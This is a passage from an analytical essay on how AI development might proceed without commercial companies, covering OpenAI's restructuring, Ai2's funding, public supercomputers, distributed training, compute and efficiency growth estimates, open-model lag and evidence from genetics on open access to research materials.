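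The charity found it hard to use its control. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days, with the support of employees who had a financial interest in the company. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that the charity reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors later valued the subsidiary at $157 billion. She agrees that OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had accepted only donations. She thinks OpenAI was unusual in how much outside investment it took, since charities often own businesses but usually own all or most of them.

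OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them, but nearly all of its own directors also sit on the company's board.

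Critics doubt that this is real independence. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, argued that under an earlier version of the plan, the company's directors would no longer have a duty to put the charitable mission ahead of investors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a coalition of nonprofits wants the foundation to diversify its holdings, because nearly all its wealth depends on one company's share price. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, considers that link an advantage because the charity gains when the company does.

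Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. After a three-week trial in May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had filed after the three-year limit, Fortune (2026) reports. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He maintains that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question is when they did it. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer took the verdict as proof that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. During the trial, OpenAI argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google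 DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

The verdict is poor evidence about whether a charity can build frontier AI, because it depended on a deadline. The founders' correspondence is more informative. OpenAI chose which documents to publish, but Musk's own emails support its claim that donations would fall far short. He could still be right that the founders profited improperly, since a project's need for investors doesn't determine who should benefit from it.

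All of these people were also planning to race Google. The $10 billion estimate was for reaching AGI before a rich competitor did, and a charity with no such competitor could have spread the cost over more years.

### Ai2's losses in 2026

Ai2 remained a charity and kept its models fully open, but it lost several of the people who built them. Ali Farhadi stepped down as its chief executive in March 2026 after more than two and a half years. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up with those companies was the best use of charitable money.

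Later that month, GeekWire reported that Farhadi was joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the Olmo project and was one of the lead researchers on the $152 million award, went with him. So did Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on models that handle images, and Sophie Lebrecht, the former chief operating officer. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington, so they could get Microsoft's computing power without leaving academia.

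A change at Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, probably contributed. The $3.1 billion foundation was created under Allen's instructions. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund was moving from general annual support to grants for specific proposals, and would favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and the fund's broader strategies were still under development.

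The fund could pay for one frontier-sized project, but the $1 billion estimated above would take about a third of its money, and companies would probably overtake the resulting model within months. A funder that also cares about health and the environment has good reason to refuse. The donor's priorities are therefore part of what limits Ai2, and would be even if its researchers were happy with their pay.

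Ai2 has kept working. All its programmes for 2026 already had funding, and in May it began using a new cluster of Nvidia B300 chips under the five-year award. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned as a research lead. On 30 November Ai2 began a week of four fully open releases with the Olmicro models. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* followed the next day, presenting a 4-billion-parameter agent for web research.

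These models are much smaller than Olmo 3, but small models are better suited to repeated experiments, and Ai2 designed Olmicro for that purpose. Their size therefore doesn't prove that Ai2 is in decline. Ai2 has new money for applied work from Google, which is giving it about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Whether Ai2 will train another large general-purpose model may depend on how much of the new cluster's time it is willing to devote to one.

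### Public supercomputers

A project that wins time on a public supercomputer can avoid its largest expense. BigScience trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer with a grant of computing time from the French national computing agency GENCI. According to *BLOOM*, Hugging Face also provided storage for the whole project and computing for development, and CoreWeave and EleutherAI donated the computing for many of the evaluations.

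Even Ai2, with a billionaire founder, used the public European supercomputer LUMI for its first Olmo model. *OLMo* (2024) credits a partnership with the chipmaker AMD and CSC, the Finnish centre that runs LUMI.

The Swiss project is the best case for this approach because it has lasted. The Swiss AI Initiative estimates that its machine, Alps, could train the 70-billion-parameter Apertus in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. For Apertus 1.5, the team continued training the existing models instead of starting again. The logged stages used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 5 for the original pretraining. A public laboratory that keeps its team and its earlier weights can therefore improve a model with much less electricity than the original training took, as long as the old design remains good enough to build on.

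Alps has about 10,700 chips of this type. If Switzerland used Alps only to train one model for a year, the machine could do between 7 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations at the speeds the Apertus team reports. That is close to the 10²⁶ reference point, which suggests that a rich country could train a very large model on hardware it already owns. But this would leave no time for experiments, and climate scientists, physicists and all other users would have to wait. Hardware is the main limit here because projects compete for time on a shared machine.

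Such projects also rely on companies for expertise. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes technical support from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia as "instrumental to the success of this effort". Without any commercial AI, somebody would still have to design the chips, and public laboratories might have to solve more technical problems alone.

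### Training spread over many owners' machines

Volunteers could in principle pool their computers. This works well for problems that divide into independent pieces, such as Folding@home's protein simulations. Training a language model this way is harder because the chips in an ordinary training run have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step. Fast cables carry that traffic inside a data centre, but home internet connections are far too slow for it.

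Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, every site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes, update a shared copy and start again from it. In the researchers' tests with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo worked about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

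The startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines on three continents worked at once, spending about 83% of their time computing instead of waiting for one another. When all the machines were in the United States, this rose to 96%. In March 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

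By the rule of thumb, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, slightly more than BLOOM and about 7% as many as Apertus. Slow connections are therefore no longer the main obstacle at this size. It is harder to find enough suitable machines, because each site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Each INTELLECT-1 machine had eight H100 chips, which together would cost $16 an hour to rent at Ai2's price.

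Few hobbyists own such a machine, and most contributors to these projects have had a commercial interest. INTELLECT-1 relied on computing from AI companies and other backers, while Covenant-72B's network pays participants in a cryptocurrency. The network's organisers have to check the updates that strangers send, because a faulty or malicious participant could spoil the model.

Distributed training makes good use of scattered chips that would otherwise be idle, but the chips and electricity still cost money. Without profit, distributed training networks would lose the payments that attract many of their participants. Universities and public computing centres may be better partners, because they already own suitable machines and can trust one another more easily.

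### Proposals for an international public laboratory

Some researchers want governments to build a much larger facility together. They usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as the example to follow, because its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. In 2023 the German non-profit LAION, which publishes open training data, started a petition for an international supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips, on which researchers would train open models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2025 and estimated that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years.

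CERN itself costs its members roughly $1.5 billion a year, about 50 times Ai2's yearly award. If an AI laboratory with the same budget spent half of it on computing, at $2 an hour per chip, it could do about 4 × 10²⁶ calculations a year. After setting aside 82% of those for exploratory work, it could train one model a year with about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the compute of Apertus. Governments already spend this much on physics, so they could afford such a laboratory. Keeping up with companies that increase their budgets every year would cost far more, which explains the think tank's higher estimate.

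Other proposals would remove the competitors. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a laboratory run by many countries that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. It would be non-commercial and put safety first, but it would not be open, because it would keep its work highly secure. Without competitors, it could set its own pace and would need less money, but the plan would work only if the major powers agreed to it and could detect anyone who broke the rules.

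In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and compared the plan to CERN. The European Union's plan is more commercial than CERN, since companies are supposed to invest in the centres alongside governments and to use them.

An international laboratory would have the money and hardware that charities lack, but it would struggle to compete for researchers if it paid ordinary public salaries while companies were still hiring. Physicists who want to use a giant particle collider have few other places to go, whereas an AI researcher at a public laboratory could get an offer from Microsoft. If companies no longer built AI, that problem would largely disappear. The laboratory would then depend mainly on governments continuing to fund it through several elections and agreeing each time on what to build next.

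## How the pace of progress would change

AI would probably advance more slowly if nobody developed it for profit, because governments and donors are unlikely to increase their spending on computers as quickly as companies have. The size of the slowdown depends on whether researchers could keep finding better methods on a budget that barely grew. Progress might continue at around 60% of its recent pace if they could, but it could fall below 20% if new methods depend heavily on large experiments.

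### Compute and better methods

A developer can make a more capable model by using more training compute or by using better methods. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much each calculation achieves compared with one using an earlier year's methods. Its yearly growth factor multiplies with that of compute. If a developer uses four times as much compute as last year, and better methods make each calculation worth six of last year's, the new model will be about as good as one trained with last year's methods and 24 times last year's compute.

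For the growth of training compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite a 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold a year for frontier models. Efficiency is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on their scores in 38 standard tests. They then assumed that

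capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained the models in each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. They could then work out b for other models, and found that it rose by about 0.297 a year at the frontier. To get the same improvement with the old methods, a developer would have needed exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, times as much compute. So efficiency grew roughly sixfold a year.

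Frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods contributed about 0.3 of that, so a little over half of the progress would have continued even if training compute had stopped growing. The formula predicts the remaining 0.25 if compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with the older estimate.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because k comes from only three families of models. The first two Llama generations imply efficiency gains of fourfold or fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Whitfill and colleagues used different data and got about 3.5-fold.

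In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reader points out in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the very largest may have taken more.

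This is close to what the Swiss supercomputer Alps could do in a year if it ran nothing else. But a non-commercial developer with that much hardware would still lack Anthropic's secret methods and the computing power for the experiments that produced them.

OpenAI's data also show how much models can improve without a better base model. In November 2026 the company published its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length. These methods were new, but the progress also required a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

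### A worked example

Suppose, in round numbers, that compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. If companies then stopped building AI and public budgets stayed flat, cheaper chips might still allow compute to grow 1.3-fold a year. If efficiency kept growing sixfold, effective compute would grow 7.8-fold.

Capability rises by roughly equal steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same amount, so growth rates should be compared by their logarithms. Log 7.8 divided by log 24 is 0.65, so AI would advance at about 65% of its former pace, even though 7.8 is only about a third of 24. Two years' worth of progress would take about three years. If efficiency growth also fell, to twofold a year, effective compute would grow only 2.6-fold a year. AI would then advance at 30% of its former pace, and two years' worth of progress would take between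 six and seven years.

The table now uses Ho and colleagues' estimates of the recent trend instead of round numbers. The growth rates after the slowdown are still assumptions.

| Scenario | Compute, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Share of former pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4.5× | 6× | 27× | 100% |
| Compute slows, methods improve as before | 1.3× | 6× | 7.8× | 62% |
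| Both slow | 1.3× | 2× | 2.6× | 29% |
| Methods slow in proportion to compute | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.8× | 17% |

The second row depends most on the uncertain efficiency estimate. It falls to 55% with the 3.5-fold growth that Whitfill and colleagues found and rises to 77% with fiftyfold growth.

These percentages also leave out the initial loss of hardware. If the non-commercial field started with a tenth of the compute that companies have, it would first have to make up that difference, which would take about 13 months if effective compute grew 7.8-fold a year and almost two and a half years if it grew 2.6-fold.

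### Why better methods need compute too

The second row of the table assumes that researchers would keep finding new methods just as quickly without a growing supply of computers. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers find out which ideas work by training models. Most of a developer's compute goes to such experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and computers as two inputs that each limit the other. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and extra computers are of little use until somebody has an idea to test. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

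speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

By this formula, a field with the same researchers but a tenth of the compute would improve its methods about 35% as fast. If half the researchers also left, the rate would fall to about 24%. The exponents are rough guesses, but any formula in which both inputs matter gives a similar kind of result.

Whitfill and colleagues built a stricter model to forecast what happens when compute growth slows. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their argument has three steps:

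1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Each time effective compute multiplies by some factor, the time horizon multiplies by a fixed power of that factor.
2. Better methods come from experiments. When the compute for experiments grows steadily, efficiency soon settles into growing at a rate proportional to it.
3. Compute for experiments and compute for training grow together, because the same investment pays for both.

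On a log scale, growth in time horizons is therefore proportional to growth in compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. The last row of the table applies this rule to efficiency.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. More compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. They don't consider this decisive, since they had only two families and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

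The second step is more doubtful because it assumes that only compute limits research, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. When the paper includes human staff in the model, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff matter more when compute growth slows much more sharply. If it fell from 4.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year while staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, this version of the model would give about 28% of the former pace. That is almost the same as the figure in the third row of the table, although a charity might struggle to keep hiring at that rate.

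The paper also applies the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Compute growth would slow sooner and more sharply in a field without profit than in OpenAI's forecasts, so by this reasoning the delays would be longer. The projected dates are outdated because they assume that, without the slowdown, the trend up to 2025 would have continued, but progress sped up in 2026.

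Some methods also work much better in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. The design might save 10% of the compute in a small run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who discovered it but could only do small runs would get little benefit. Part of what looks like progress in methods therefore comes from growing compute.

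Davidson thinks this effect is small for a company whose compute stops growing, because he guesses that companies measure their efficiency gains over periods when compute grows only a few-fold. It could be larger for charities and universities that had a tenth of the hardware, since some methods that companies rely on might barely help them.

The slowdown could also be smaller. Researchers who are short of compute have more reason to look for methods that need less of it, and laboratories that published everything would not have to repeat one another's failed experiments. Still, 30% seems a better guess than 60% if budgets stopped growing. That guess would be wrong if governments decided to spend as freely as companies do.

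### AI that speeds up AI research

AI now does part of the work of improving AI, which could make these estimates too high or too low. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

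METR found that Anthropic's scores on a capability index similar to Epoch AI's had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR put the overall speed-up on well-specified tasks at about double, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

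The result is sensitive to the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to this kind of test. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

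METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This counts against the strict version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress can't speed up unless compute does. But Tadepalli points out that training is only part of a company's total compute. A company whose researchers get more done with AI has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. If Anthropic did this in proportion to that gain, he calculates, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

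A large speedup in one kind of work can produce a much smaller speedup in overall progress. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The gain shrinks because engineering is only one part of research labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

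OpenAI may be speeding up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that perplexity across 13 of its models has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't mean the models are improving seven times as fast, since perplexity leaves out post-training, where most of the earlier progress happened. The test also used a small set of text. The sudden change could come from better methods, bigger training runs, help from AI or some combination.

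A field without a profit motive would also have AI assistants, but they would only be as good as the models it had built. If those models improved more slowly, their help with research would arrive later, which would slow progress further. Running large teams of AI agents would also take compute that the field needed for experiments.

AI assistants could eventually make it matter less that charities can't match company salaries, because a small team with good agents might do the work of a large one. A charity can already pay to use a company's model for this, but it couldn't if no companies were making models.

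### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models stay close behind closed ones, which can give the impression that profit makes little difference to speed. Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months using METR's time horizons. Mozilla based its estimate on closed models handling tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could, and on closed models taking around 5.5 months to double their time horizons.

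By the same calculation, open models are doubling theirs every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That seems unlikely, since open developers mostly follow a leader, so the trends probably rest on too few models to extend very far. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites a lag of four to eight months for models released up to October 2025.

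An average also hides large differences between tasks. Mozilla found that open models matched closed ones at building websites. But in a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

The same lag between open and closed models can mean a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. The average gap between them is eight points on Epoch AI's capability index. The highest score among models that don't reason at length before answering rose by only seven points in the nine months from May 2024 to February 2025.

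Fully open models from non-commercial developers are further behind. Nobody seems to track their lag systematically, but there are three rough ways to estimate it.

BLOOM came out in July 2022, about two years after GPT-3, with almost exactly the same number of parameters.

Another way to estimate the lag is to compare Olmo 3, released in November 2025, with Qwen 3, the model Ai2 was trying to catch up with, which came out seven months earlier. Open-weight models were then four to eight months behind closed ones, so adding the two gaps puts Olmo 3 about 11 to 15 months behind the frontier. The true figure is probably higher, because the version of Qwen 3 that Ai2 used for comparison was not the strongest open model of its time.

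The third starts from compute. The compute needed to match an earlier model falls much faster than the compute needed to build the first model of its kind. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute from 2023 to 2025, and found that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Critics object that this rate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute inefficiently, making later models look more efficient by comparison. If the rate is right, a developer with as much compute as Apertus used could match a model that took 10²⁶ calculations after 8 to 12 months, and one with as much as Olmo 3 used could do so after 13 to 20 months. Both figures assume that the non-commercial team knows the best methods available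 at the time, which it often doesn't.

Together these suggest a lag of one to two years. It may be growing, since Olmo 3 is now a year old and Ai2's latest releases are much smaller models.

### Why a short lag says little about a world without profit

Neither the four-month lag nor the longer one shows how fast AI would advance without companies. Most of the open-weight models behind the four-month figure come from businesses, and both these businesses and the closed developers would lose their funding if profit disappeared.

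Open developers also save money by following a leader, since they can skip approaches the leader has dropped. Some train their models on the answers of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of efficiency, because such models benefit from compute beyond their own training run. A follower that needs one-sixteenth of the compute the leader needed a year ago may not have found all of those efficiency gains itself.

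The lag also can't show how fast the followers would progress on their own, because it measures only their distance from the leader. If every company stopped tomorrow, charities and universities would soon have the most capable models still under development, and their lag would be zero even if they took ten years to make the next major advance. They would have to choose which expensive ideas to test without knowing whether any worked, and pay for the failures themselves.

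## What free sharing does to later research, including research on safety

Charities and universities with no companies to follow could at least learn from one another by publishing everything they tried. But sharing also lets others benefit from a discovery without paying for it, which can weaken the incentive to do expensive work. Economists have measured these effects in genetics, and most of their results favour free access. In AI, fully open models have made new kinds of research possible, including research on safety, although these models are much smaller than the ones that worry people most.

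### Two opposed effects

Murray and her co-authors describe the trade-off with a simple model in Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), *Of Mice and Academics*. One researcher makes a discovery and another turns it into a product. The expected payoff from starting the work is

payoff = p × A × (pV − s − w) − w

where p is the chance that each stage succeeds, V is the value of the product and w is the wage for each stage. Openness affects the other two quantities. It raises s, the share of the reward that goes to the second researcher at the expense of the first, but it also raises A, the chance that the discovery reaches somebody who can develop it.

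Suppose that p is one half, V is 100 and w is 5. If the discoverer restricts access, s might be 0 and A might be 0.4, for a payoff of 4. If openness raised s to 10 but left A unchanged, the payoff would fall to 2. If it also doubled A to 0.8, the payoff would rise to 9. So sharing can make even the first stage more attractive if it brings in enough people who can use the result.

The paper also explains why universities may be better suited to early research and companies to later research. A company can order its researchers to take the most practical route, but it has to pay them extra for giving up their freedom. A university pays less, but it reaches the next stage less often because some of its researchers follow their own interests. The company's control is worth the extra pay only when the next stage is valuable enough, which is more likely when the research is close to a finished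 product. By this reasoning, a field without a profit motive would lose less in basic research than in product development.

### Genes that a company controlled for two years

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories followed a rule to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a company formed in 1998 to do the same job faster, published an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. It kept control of the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced.

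Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research but could not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, treated this as a natural experiment, an event that happens to expose similar things to different conditions. Celera had controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

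Celera's genes might have been less interesting, because the public project had prioritized genes with known medical value. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the difference shrank to 20–30%. She also followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased as soon as they entered the public domain.

Her cleanest test used only Celera genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes would be re-sequenced later. Both groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year. However, when the data ended in 2009, scientists still knew less about the effects of the genes released in 2003, although the difference was not statistically significant in every year. One extra year of restrictions may therefore have set back knowledge of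 those genes by about a year, without later research closing the gap.

In theory, Celera and a company that wanted to make a test could have agreed on a price that suited both, but the timing of the negotiation makes this difficult. Suppose a test costs 6 to develop and earns 10. If the companies negotiate beforehand, they can split the profit of 4. If they negotiate after the developer has spent the 6, and split the 10 equally, the developer gets 5 and loses 1. A developer who expects this won't start. Williams cites research that found companies in chemicals and pharmaceuticals set only 23% of their licences in advance.

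These results are evidence against restricting access, but not against the profit motive. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Celera's restrictions covered only 6% of genes, so cutting research on those genes by 20% to 30% would have reduced research on the whole genome by less than 2%. If Celera caused the genome to be finished even a few months earlier, it may have done more good than harm. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have been better still. For example, a government could have bought Celera's rights and released the data, so the company would have earned money and later researchers wouldn't have had to negotiate for access.

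### Research mice after a company lifted its restrictions

The second natural experiment concerns mice genetically engineered for research. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on the methods used to make two kinds: Cre-lox mice, which let scientists switch genes on in particular types of cell, and Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. DuPont restricted how academics could use both kinds and claimed rights over later discoveries. In agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in the late 1990s, it dropped those claims and gave academics a free licence. A non-profit laboratory supplied the mice.

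Murray and her co-authors studied 2,171 engineered or naturally mutated mice, each first described in its own paper. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite that paper, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. The agreements covered 130 of the mice. Most of the rest were "knock-out" mice, made by a method whose patent holder, the University of Utah, never enforced its rights against academics.

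After allowing about two years for new work to reach print, Murray and colleagues found that citations to the mice that had become freely available were 30% higher than predicted from the comparison group. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. Citations by senior scientists who had not used a particular mouse before rose by 38%, whereas the 13% rise among previous users was not statistically significant. The papers also covered more varied subjects.

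In the final 2016 version of the paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues also report that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is the most direct evidence in these studies against the fear that sharing discourages the first stage of research. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion and colleagues, 2010) found that companies' patenting on Cre-lox mice did not seem to change.

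But the agreements were a mild test of that fear. They freed only academic use, so DuPont could presumably still charge companies. Academics also kept their main reward, since a mouse that more people use brings its creator more citations. If nobody got credit, scientists might have less reason to make a new mouse and give it away.

### Why gene patents had no such effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found by two methods that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research and commercial investment. Comparing patented genes with all other genes would be misleading, because patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them. The first method therefore compared genes named in successful US patent applications with genes named in unsuccessful ones. The second used the fact that some patent examiners are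 more lenient than others, which makes the outcome of an application partly a matter of luck.

This result is compatible with the other two if access matters more than legal ownership. An inventor has to disclose a gene in order to patent it, and academics can often use a patented gene without being sued. But Celera's commercial users needed a contract, and researchers who wanted a Cre-lox mouse had to get one from someone who had it. The results could also differ because of the methods, since all three studies had to estimate what would have happened to the same gene or mouse under other rules.

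### How far the results carry over to AI

Closed AI companies restrict access more tightly than Celera or DuPont did. Anyone could view Celera's sequences, and scientists had described DuPont's mice in journals. Outsiders can't see a closed model's weights or training data. The loss to later research could therefore be larger than the 20% to 30% that Williams found, but nobody has measured it.

The cost of computing limits the benefit of free sharing to later research, because publishing a method mainly helps people who can pay to apply it. A geneticist could study a newly released gene with equipment the laboratory already had, but a university that can't afford a frontier training run has little use for instructions on how to do one.

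Releasing weights is more useful to a small laboratory because the developer has already paid for the training. Anyone who downloads the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gets the result of $2.75 million worth of computing. The model fits on a single H100 chip, which rents for about $2 an hour at the price used earlier. Free access to the largest models helps well-funded groups most, because those models are expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter, holding the weights takes 35 H100s, or $70 an hour, and altering the model takes considerably more.

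### What researchers have done with fully open models

EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023 to let researchers study how models change during training and as they get larger. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). EleutherAI trained them all on the same texts in the same order.

Researchers have used Pythia to study memorisation, which matters because a model that repeats its training text can reveal private information. They give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. They need the training data to interpret the result, because a correct continuation might otherwise be a lucky guess at a common phrase. They can also use the checkpoints to compare the model before and after training on the passage.

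*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) studies how language abilities form by testing 27 checkpoints from Pythia's training, including ones saved after the first, second and fourth weight updates. It also follows Olmo 3 through more than 1.4 million updates in the first stage of pretraining.

Fully open releases also let outsiders check the developers' own records. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 2's training to study how social biases arise. It reports that the published main version of the smallest model did not match the checkpoint that should have produced it, and warns that this may have affected its comparison between stages. Outsiders could find the mismatch because the files needed to check for it were public.

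Researchers can also use freely shared models and training data to check whether test scores are misleading. A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the questions, a problem called contamination. Developers can search for exact copies, but reworded questions are easier to miss. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that reworded questions can make progress look greater than it is. This matters for safety because governments and companies use similar tests to decide whether a model is dangerous.

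Ai2 also lists studies of bias in medical uses, of how models reason about drug names, and of whether a model's knowledge ends on the date its developer gives. Ai2 has an interest in presenting its models as essential, and researchers could do parts of this work with weights alone. But they have no good substitute for the training text when they want to trace an answer back to it.

### A study that followed models through post-training

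*Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how models use their internal information to produce answers. This matters for safety because people usually judge a model by its answers, which may be a poor guide to the information it holds. The researchers studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from Google, Alibaba, Ai2 and the Apertus team.

For all six, they compared the base model with the finished version. They needed only the weights of both, which Google and Alibaba publish. This comparison can show a change, but not which part of post-training caused it.

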